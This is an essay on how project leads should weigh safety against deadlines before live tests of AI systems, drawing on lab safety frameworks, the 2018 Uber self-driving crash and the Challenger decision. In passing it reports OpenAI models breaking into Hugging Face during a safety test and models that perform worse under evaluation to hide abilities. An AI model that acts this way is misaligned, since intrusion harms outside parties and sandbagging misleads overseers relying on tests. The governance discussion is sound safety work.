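# What a senior AI project lead owes to safety when a deadline for live testing is near

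## What a project lead decides, and how a live test differs from a laboratory test

The project lead on an artificial intelligence (AI) project is the person answerable for the system's technical delivery, whatever their job title. The system may be a chatbot, a self-driving car, or an agent, which is a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. At some point the lead has to recommend or decide whether the prototype is ready for a live test, a trial in which it can affect people or systems outside the project. The recorded decision to start, postpone, restrict or cancel a live test or a release is called a go/no-go decision. By the time this decision is due, the funder, whoever pays for the project and can set its dates, usually has a date in mind. The funder may be an investor, a client, a grant-giver or the company's own executives.

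### From the laboratory to the public

Engineers normally test a system in stages before releasing it to the public. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for testing AI under containment, sets out a sequence for machines that act in the physical world. It begins with an offline benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule, which gives engineers an error rate but doesn't show how the system handles the consequences of its own actions. In simulation, the system acts and an artificial world responds, but the responses are only as realistic as the model behind them. The team then connects the real software to the simulated world, and after that the real devices, to find integration and timing faults. A supervised field trial follows, in real conditions but with limits on what the machine may do. This stage gives the team its first records of real incidents, and it is the first in which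 the machine can directly harm people. The team keeps monitoring the system after release because conditions drift away from the ones it tested.

A good field trial does not make up for inadequate earlier work. If two software processes occasionally finish in the wrong order and nobody logged it, more test driving will not reveal the cause.

Developers of chatbots and agents use a shorter sequence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides it into research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal deployment to the company's own staff, and external deployment to everyone else, with a safety review before each advance. These labels can mislead. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation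 Apollo Research, as concluding that external deployment "is just no longer the important barrier for harm". That is probably too strong for cars, since a car in a simulator can hardly injure a pedestrian. But it is a good reason to define a live test by who can get hurt rather than by the stage's name in the project plan.

The people exposed to a prototype in a laboratory test have mostly chosen to take part, while those exposed to it in a live test mostly have not. In 2018, Uber's self-driving prototype killed a pedestrian in Arizona who had not agreed to be part of a test, a death that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Ibo van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its risks and benefits from past use. Putting such a technology into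 the world is therefore an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it one.

Doctors who run a drug trial ask each patient for consent, and Martin and Schinzinger, two writers on engineering ethics, proposed the same principle for engineers. Van de Poel finds it hard to apply. It may be impossible to identify everyone a new technology could affect. Even if it were possible, each person would hold a veto, however large the benefit to the rest. The information a reasonable person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet, which is the most awkward problem for a project lead because the trial is supposed to produce it. As a fallback, Martin and Schinzinger suggest publishing what is known and letting a group that represents the people at risk consent on their behalf. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous, which would again give each member a veto, or may decide by majority,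 in which case he doubts that "consent" is still the right word. His doubts seem fair, but a lead who has presented the plan to the residents of a street has still done more than one who has not.

Some mistakes also become permanent in a live test. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* points out that a proper experiment runs under controlled conditions, so that the experimenter can stop it. Stopping prevents further harm, but it does not heal an injury or undo a leak of private data. Van de Poel connects this to David Collingridge's dilemma: a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows its effects, but hard to change by the time people know them. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust.

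Projects test outside the laboratory because laboratory results predict real use poorly. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between a model's performance in optimised test conditions and what happens when real people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes error-prone models that had scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. It also cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Some models do worse under evaluation than elsewhere, so a poor score may hide an important ability.

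### The terms, through a delivery robot

In an invented example, a start-up has built a robot the size of a picnic cooler that carries groceries along pavements, and the project lead wants to try it on one street. Months earlier, she wrote down an acceptance criterion, which is a condition set in advance that the system must meet before it goes live. Her criterion requires the robot to stop short of a dummy in all of 1,000 runs in a fenced yard. The yard test is therefore a blocking evaluation, meaning that failure stops the launch. The team also measures how smoothly the robot climbs kerbs, but that result only informs the decision.

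Writing the criterion early matters because one written in the last week tends to describe whatever the prototype can already do. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* includes the same order among its practices for AI developers: specifying risk thresholds beforehand, committing to safeguards at each threshold, and being prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

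The robot passes because it never touched the dummy. In two of the runs, however, it stopped, waited, and then rolled forward thirty centimetres. The roll is an anomaly, meaning unexpected behaviour that nobody can yet explain. An anomaly needs a disposition, which is a recorded decision on what to do about it, and a promise to keep an eye on it does not count as one. The team can fix the roll, bound it (for example, by capping the speed so that a roll could not hurt anyone), accept it with reasons, or let it block the launch.

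Suppose the lead caps the speed and goes ahead. In the first week the robot rolls towards a pushchair, and the attendant walking behind it grabs the handle. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not because of luck or a last safeguard. By the fifth week there have been forty rolls, and the attendants have a nickname for them and no longer log them. This is normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the design as normal because nothing bad has happened yet.

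Even a robot that never rolled would pose some risk, since a driver backing out of a gateway may not see a machine that low. A named person must accept the residual risk, which is what remains after the safeguards. The lead can keep it small with a staged rollout, which starts with a small group and expands only if set conditions are met. She could start with two robots in daylight, then run six, then add evenings. If new software causes problems, she can order a rollback, which returns users to the earlier version.

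She also needs a stop rule, written before the test, that sets when it must end without further debate. Her rule is that after any contact with a person, all robots come off the street that day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a real stop rule. When OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is useful because it makes a pause the default when the teams are in doubt, although "expected to" leaves room for argument that a hard cut-off would not.

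Finally, she can set all this out in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Hers covers one street, in daylight, with an attendant, so it doesn't support a launch in the next town.

### Who can say no

On a project this small the lead may decide alone. In a larger organisation the safety team, the executives, the funder, outside evaluators and a regulator may all have a say, and it is easy to confuse the kinds of authority they hold. Someone with authority to recommend can advise the decider, who is free to ignore the advice. Someone with authority to block can keep a test from starting whatever the others think. Someone with authority to accept residual risk declares the remaining danger tolerable and answers for that decision afterwards.

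OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, separates these roles on paper. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also assesses residual risk and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can therefore overrule the group's objections. Under the company's first framework, quoted in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the board explicitly had the right to reverse leadership's decisions. According to a job advertisement reported by SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's head of preparedness determines when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release, which is closer to a power to block.

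At Anthropic, a competing developer, internal experts draft a risk report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. Ordinarily, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires both bodies to approve the decision when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already impose much of the danger. This extra check is sensible because a developer with competitors can always make that argument. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, and can choose to send the report to an executive who does not answer to the officer.

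Outside evaluators have a weaker position. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms, which cover what assessors can see and publish but don't give them a veto. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

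What regulators can forbid varies by country and product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that regulators be able to block commercial releases of the most advanced models, and even internal training, where they judge the risk unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

In guidance that it is now revising, NIST, the US standards institute, lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. NIST advises organisations to document the remaining risks they have accepted and to tell the system's users about them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to write down why it considers the risk acceptable, and foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the delivery robot, one such condition would be a school opening on the street.

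An executive can accept a risk to the company's money or reputation. It is much less clear how anyone in the company could accept a risk of injury on behalf of a passer-by, and van de Poel's difficulties with consent apply here too. The funder often has no formal part in the safety decision, but when the funder is the company's own leadership, the people who accept the residual risk also set the date, which is awkward.

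### Where the date comes from

The date of a live test is often set for ordinary business reasons. An investor may have promised the next instalment after a working demonstration, a client may have booked a hall, or the chief executive may have named a month on stage. If development then overruns and the date doesn't move, testing is cut short because it comes last. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model where they used to get weeks, and that they share a single, usage-capped connection with others. These are the testers' own accounts, and Axios doesn't say how many gave them, but overruns commonly squeeze the last stage of building projects too.

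Competition adds to the deadline pressure. According to Mathur, Amodei called a six-week postponement substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this weakened its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories held to comparable standards. A project lead can see a competitor's launch announcement but usually not the tests behind it. Safety measures also use computing power. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing work it covers.

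The funder has reasonable grounds for opposing delay. A start-up with four months of wages left cannot fix anything after the money runs out. Delay also keeps the product from people who would benefit from it, and for a medical tool or a safer car, that may itself lead to deaths. Some faults show up only in use, so a team that waits for certainty in the laboratory may wait forever. NIST holds that a decision to deploy should weigh costs and benefits as well as risks and draw on a broad set of interested parties. On that view, the project lead should consider the funder's reasons and those of pedestrians.

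The funder's reasons support testing soon, somewhere, in some form, but they have no bearing on why the robot rolls forward. The lead can often offer a compromise, such as a test in a fenced square with volunteers, which would answer some of the open questions and might also satisfy the investor. Sometimes no compromise is good enough. In August 2026, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new safety requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. She said this after the Hugging Face break-in, which made such a rule easier to defend than it would have been in June.

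### Judging the decision afterwards

Suppose that in the sixth week the robot knocks someone down. Neither the injury nor the five weeks without one is enough to show whether the lead decided well. Anyone judging her has to ask what was known when she approved the test, what was recorded, and who could have stopped it. If nobody had ever seen the robot roll, she may have been unlucky. If the attendants had seen forty rolls and recorded only two, she may not have known something her own staff knew, and an investigator would find that out from the log. If a safety engineer had objected, it matters a great deal whether he had the authority to keep the robots off the street or could only advise her.

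## Uber's self-driving prototype on public roads, 2018

At 9:58 pm on Sunday 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving prototypes struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The only person inside was an operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's logs, cabin video and Uber's records, and covers the months before the crash as well as the last few seconds.

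### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg early enough, 5.6 seconds before impact and from about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict where she would go. Uber's software assigned each object to a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle, then predicted its path partly from its class and partly from its earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, would probably continue along that lane. But whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and started again. It treated anything in the class "other" as stationary.

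Herzberg's class kept changing, as the NTSB's reconstruction shows:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane |
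| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software detects an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

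The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted by default that she might be crossing, because she was away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing only by tracking her consistently as a pedestrian.

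The software placed her in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber intended the delay to allow time for checking that the hazard was real and for the operator to take over. After that second, the car braked if it could still avoid a collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

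This last rule is hard to defend, since a pedestrian's chance of survival depends heavily on the car's speed. Braking at 7 m/s² for one second slows a car by nearly 16 mph. The reduction would have been smaller here, because the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate under the jerk limit. The car did slow from 44 to 39 mph before it hit Herzberg, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

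The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone, placed low in the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again about one second before. She braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap earlier. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet computer, but its log recorded no interaction at that time.

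An attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. The road curved before the crash site, so the NTSB did not assume that a driver would have seen Herzberg as early as the radar did. The car came out of the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. Street lighting was adequate. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet.

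Herzberg also took a risk by crossing in front of an approaching car where the law required her to give way. Methamphetamine may have affected her judgement. Signs on the central reservation forbade pedestrians to cross, although it also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath.

### The safeguards Uber removed

Uber expected its software to fail sometimes, as anyone testing a prototype should. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real ones. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. People at Uber therefore knew that pedestrians crossed between junctions, yet the software did not properly account for this. Whether this flaw was tolerable depended on what else would stop the car.

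The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could recognise pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said that their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the brakes could not choose between competing commands. Switching Volvo's systems off avoided those conflicts but removed an independent check on Uber's software. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results deserve some caution because the simulation was the manufacturer's own and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy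 or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber added the one-second delay because immature software raises false alarms, and it did not want cars making violent manoeuvres for no reason. This was a reasonable worry. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, another vehicle ran into the back of a test car. The delay gave the software time to drop a false alarm, but it also suspended automatic braking when there was least time to spare, and Uber relied on an operator whom the car did not warn. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable. It objected more to combining the delay with a system that would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable.

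Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October, after it had installed a tablet that made note-taking easier. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The change also removed a second observer and, as the Board points out, a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. Vasquez would very likely not have watched a television show with a colleague in the next seat. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

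Uber could have found out about the operator's phone use. A camera faced the operator, and company policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible offence, and Uber could not document how often they did so. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in these checks. Despite its policy, Uber dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine. The number should have alarmed someone, because such infrequent checks had probably missed other offenders. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash. Checking so seldom presumably saved supervisors time, since the Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators.

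Nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these decisions. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was expected to cover safety as well, but had no experience managing it. The NTSB doesn't say why Uber chose this arrangement. It probably saved money and avoided some arguments, but it left the same person responsible for keeping the tests running and for stopping them if necessary.

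Together, these decisions made the operator's attention almost the only protection for a pedestrian whom the software had misread, though several of them look respectable individually. People are bad at watching a machine that usually works. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. An operator can therefore become less attentive as a prototype improves, so a project lead who removes other protections because the system is performing well may be removing them when they are most needed.

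### What journalists reported about pressure

None of the NTSB's 19 findings concerns the schedule. The evidence about it comes from journalists, who relied mostly on leaked documents and unnamed employees.

Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving programme, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). He decided to keep it and planned to visit Phoenix in April. The Arizona team saw the visit as a critical opportunity to show him progress. Fortune (2018), citing the same report, reported that Uber also planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

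The cars were far from ready for public roads. Wakabayashi (2018), in *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, reported that Uber was having difficulty meeting a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Its competitor Waymo claimed an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The roads were different and the companies may have counted interventions differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

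Business Insider published the most detailed account in November 2018, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. A year earlier, a member of the product team had circulated requirements for a public demonstration that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride. Uber had previously counted harsh braking as a bad experience, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Two days after the requirements went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They restored some of the swerving a few weeks later, but not the hard braking.

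The engineers wrote in their email that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, which is close to the explanation Uber later gave the NTSB. One employee pointed out that gentler reactions might also produce a smoother ride, and the timing looks damning. However, the two messages do not establish that the first caused the second, and the engineers may have had both comfort and false alarms in mind.

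The evidence of pressure to accumulate miles is better, because the official record partly supports it. Eric Meyhofer, who led the division, wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures such as miles driven, according to half a dozen employees and documents that Business Insider reviewed. Having one operator per car let the same staff cover more miles, and Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. Matousek noted in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* that some employees were worried about the change when it happened.

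Uber later acknowledged in a safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", Business Insider reported. An operator who knows that managers want long runs without interventions has a reason not to take the wheel when she should. Former employees also described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received the bonuses and that it had since ended them.

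Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing-operations group, emailed an 890-word warning to Meyhofer, to the vice president of software, and to five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* made the email public. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. According to Fortune (2018), he also wrote that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February. Smart Cities Dive reported that he listed accidents Uber had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove along the pavement.

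Two secondhand summaries give further details, but they are weaker evidence than the email. Packt reports that Miller had described a near miss in November 2017 and been told that such incidents "happen all of the time". If that is accurate, it is a clear case of normalisation of deviance. The Verge Today (2018) adds that Miller recommended putting the second operator back in each car.

Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. Damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone, but Uber reported only 37 to the NTSB for a year and a half. Miller may have included damage that occurred during manual driving, which Uber's total excludes, or Uber may have recorded too few incidents. The discrepancy was a good reason to check his claims, and the email had reached people with the authority to stop the tests while they were checked.

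Business Insider describes an angry email that a lead safety driver sent at about the same time, possibly the same one, and concludes that Meyhofer had no chance to act on it before the crash. Although five days was too short to retrain hundreds of operators, he could have parked the cars.

The company's leaders disputed the press accounts. Answering an employee's question, Meyhofer suggested that reporters had looked for "sensational bits" from former employees and people who had never worked there. Business Insider replied that its sources had all been employees on the day of the crash. They therefore had direct knowledge, but some may also have had grievances. The accounts of motive remain less well established than the findings about what Uber switched off.

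### What Uber changed, and what the Board asked for

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor directed the state to suspend the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had reversed most of the decisions described above. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now accounted for jaywalkers and kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact.

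Volvo's safety systems now stayed on as well. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies worked out which system's braking command should take priority. The technical conflict had been real, but engineers solved it within nine months. Uber also told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms at the new, lower speed. When it simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, on an accident it had since studied closely, so the result shows that it had fixed this failure but is little evidence that it had fixed others.

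The organisational changes may have mattered more. Uber set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, led by people with experience in the field, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing over a safety concern. It also began to build a safety management system, a formal process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. Uber expected this to take four to five years. The NTSB said the changes began to address the deficiencies. Pressure to show progress continued, however. Internal documents reviewed by Business Insider show that Meyhofer's senior team heard in September 2018 that the division needed a highly public demonstration by 2019.

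The NTSB made six recommendations, only one of them to Uber, which it asked to finish the safety management system. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal vehicle standards. The NTSB wanted the agency to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving prototypes on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. They were voluntary at the time, and only 16 developers had filed one when the NTSB issued its report, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

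The Board also recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that it have experts review each application. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. Twenty months after Herzberg's death, Arizona had suspended Uber but had not changed its requirements, so any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

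### Who answered for the crash

Arizona prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber or any of its managers. Business Insider reported that Uber settled a lawsuit brought by Herzberg's daughter and husband.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency only as contributing factors. But the Board's job is to prevent future accidents, and under its rules it does not assign fault or blame, so its finding of probable cause does not settle who was at fault.

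The case against Vasquez is still strong. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered the company's rule against phones. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and lack of knowledge as causes. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is only partly convincing. Complacency explains why someone's eyes drift from the road after an uneventful hour, but Vasquez put the phone in place before she left the garage and streamed the show for the entire trip. Both Uber and Herzberg were entitled to expect an adult to obey a rule against something so obviously dangerous.

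There are also reasons not to charge managers. Several teams made the decisions, most of which had an engineering or operational justification. Arizona had very few rules that Uber could have broken, and switching off Volvo's systems did not violate any federal standard. The Board found that an inadequate safety culture was behind the company's failures, and it is difficult to convict a person for that.

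Treating Vasquez's conviction or acquittal as the end of the matter is hard to defend. Uber's occasional checks had caught 18 people using phones, so a different operator might well have been looking down that night too. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place. He did not excuse Vasquez or Herzberg. But if the crash was predictable, the people best placed to predict it were those who could see the incident reports and knew which safeguards were off. They could have restored the second operator or watched the recordings at modest cost, whereas Vasquez could change nothing about the car.

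Punishing only the operator also gives the next project lead the wrong incentive. It suggests that a company can save the cost of a second safeguard by relying on one person's attention, then leave that person to answer for the result.

Charging Vasquez was defensible, but charging her alone meant that no criminal court examined the larger share of the preventable risk. Whether any particular manager deserved a charge is less clear, partly because the public record of managers' decisions is thin, while Vasquez's conduct was on video. The NTSB's report does not name the person who approved testing with one operator, or anyone who formally accepted the added risk, and Uber had no safety plan that would have required a name.

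## The Challenger launch decision, 1986, and experiments on near misses

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch because the cold might stop the rubber seals in the joints from working. Their managers overruled them in about half an hour. A manager signed for the added risk, whereas Uber's records left it unclear who had accepted it. The Challenger launch is one of the best-documented go/no-go decisions because the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, questioned the main participants.

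Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed each joint between segments with two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup. At ignition, gas pressure pushes the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts. The pressure also bends the joint and widens the gap, so the ring has a fraction of a second to follow the metal. Cold rubber is stiffer and follows more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring moves too late, gas blows past it, and by then the gap may be too wide for the backup to seal.

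### The evening before launch

Thiokol's engineers learned of the freezing forecast on the afternoon of 27 January, after high winds forced NASA to cancel that day's launch. At 8:45 pm they began presenting their charts by telephone to NASA officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, and at the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any flight.

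Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then challenged the engineers' analysis. The worst leak had occurred on the 53°F flight, but soot had also got past a ring at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to predict which flights would leak. He also objected to inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. At that point, Thiokol could effectively block the launch.

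NASA's objections had some basis. Its officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. When someone asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he said he couldn't.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, could see why NASA disputed the 53°F limit, but he had a simpler objection. As he understood it, Thiokol was supposed to have qualified the motor only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, because so large a mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours of extreme cold. He was surely right, since a criterion that a booster would pass in almost any weather did not test its seals.

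Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, and Thiokol's staff muted the line for about thirty minutes. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and stopped when he saw he wasn't persuading them. Boisjoly tried again with photographs of the soot. By his account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision among themselves.

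When the call resumed, Kilminster recommended launching. The managers had reasoned that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the backup would seal if the primary did not. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly told the Commission that he had had his say and that managers were entitled to decide after hearing an engineer out. A formal dissent procedure might have carried his objection further.

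The dispute never reached the officials in charge of the launch. Reinartz had decided not to refer it to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. The launch director later testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about the dispute. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, but he never had the chance to object before the launch. The Commission also found that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

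### From showing it is safe to showing it will fail

Lund was used to defending Thiokol's readiness to NASA officials who looked for weaknesses in it. He testified that he and his colleagues tried that evening to prove to NASA that the motor would not work, and could not. He realised only days later that the roles had switched, though Boisjoly had felt the change during the call. Boisjoly said that engineers in a normal readiness review had to show that they had enough data to launch.

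This change decided the outcome because the evidence was inconclusive. Such evidence would stop a launch if engineers had to show that it was safe, but not if they had to show that it would fail. In the fax that Kilminster signed that night, Thiokol described the temperature data as "not conclusive" and recommended launching. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have met the reversed standard. Even on the day of the launch, only one of the six joints failed.

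Mulloy had an argument for putting the burden on Thiokol. Kilminster had certified the boosters as ready on 9 January without mentioning the seals, and NASA could fairly ask a contractor to explain a new restriction a few hours before launch. But explaining a restriction is much easier than proving that a disaster will happen. The 24 successful flights were also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Even with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on every launch, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. None of those flights had tested the seals below 53°F.

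Thiokol could have avoided much of this argument by setting a temperature limit earlier. It had told Marshall in February 1985 that cold made leaks more likely. That spring it squeezed O-rings between metal plates, then moved the plates apart to imitate the opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. If Thiokol had already set a limit based on these results, it would not have had to argue for one, and NASA would have had to justify an exception.

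### The flights left off the chart

The managers looked for a temperature effect only among the flights with "thermal distress", meaning that heat had affected a ring, or that gas had eroded it or got past it. Three rings had suffered distress at 53°F and two at 75°F, with single cases in between, so there was no obvious trend. They left out the flights without distress. The Commission later published the record for every flight, which gives these totals for the joints between booster segments:

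| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with distress | Flights without distress |
|---|---:|---:|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66 to 70°F | 2 | 8 |
| 72 to 81°F | 1 | 8 |

The table lists damaged flights at every temperature, so a reader has to look at the undamaged flights to see that every cold launch had damage. The table covers 23 flights because the boosters from one early mission sank before anyone could inspect them. The Commission appears to have counted that mission as a warm launch without damage.

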